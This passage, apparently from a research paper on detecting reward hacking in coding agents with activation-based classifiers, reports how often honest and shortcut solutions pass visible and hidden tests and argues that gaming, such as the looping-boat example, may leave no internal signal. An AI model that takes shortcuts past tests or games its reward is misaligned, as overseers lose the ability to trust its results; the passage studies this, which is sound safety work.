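A classifier that detects every shortcut still does not measure whether the agent met the goal. After training with the stronger activation penalties, 27% to 32% of attempts passed the visible tests honestly, but only 16% to 17% of attempts did so and also passed the hidden tests. So about a third to a half of the honest passes were wrong. They contained no shortcut for the classifier to detect, because the agent had tried to solve the problem and made a mistake that the visible tests missed.

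Conversely, in 150 runs with read-only tests, the agent took a shortcut but its program still passed the hidden tests. Some of these programs may fail on other inputs, but the shortcut alone does not prove that they do.

An agent may also game its reward without any internal sign of doing so. The agent steering the looping boat, for example, may process a target in the lagoon exactly as it processes one on the course. A classifier could still learn to recognise the lagoon, but only from labels that recorded whether the boat finished the race.
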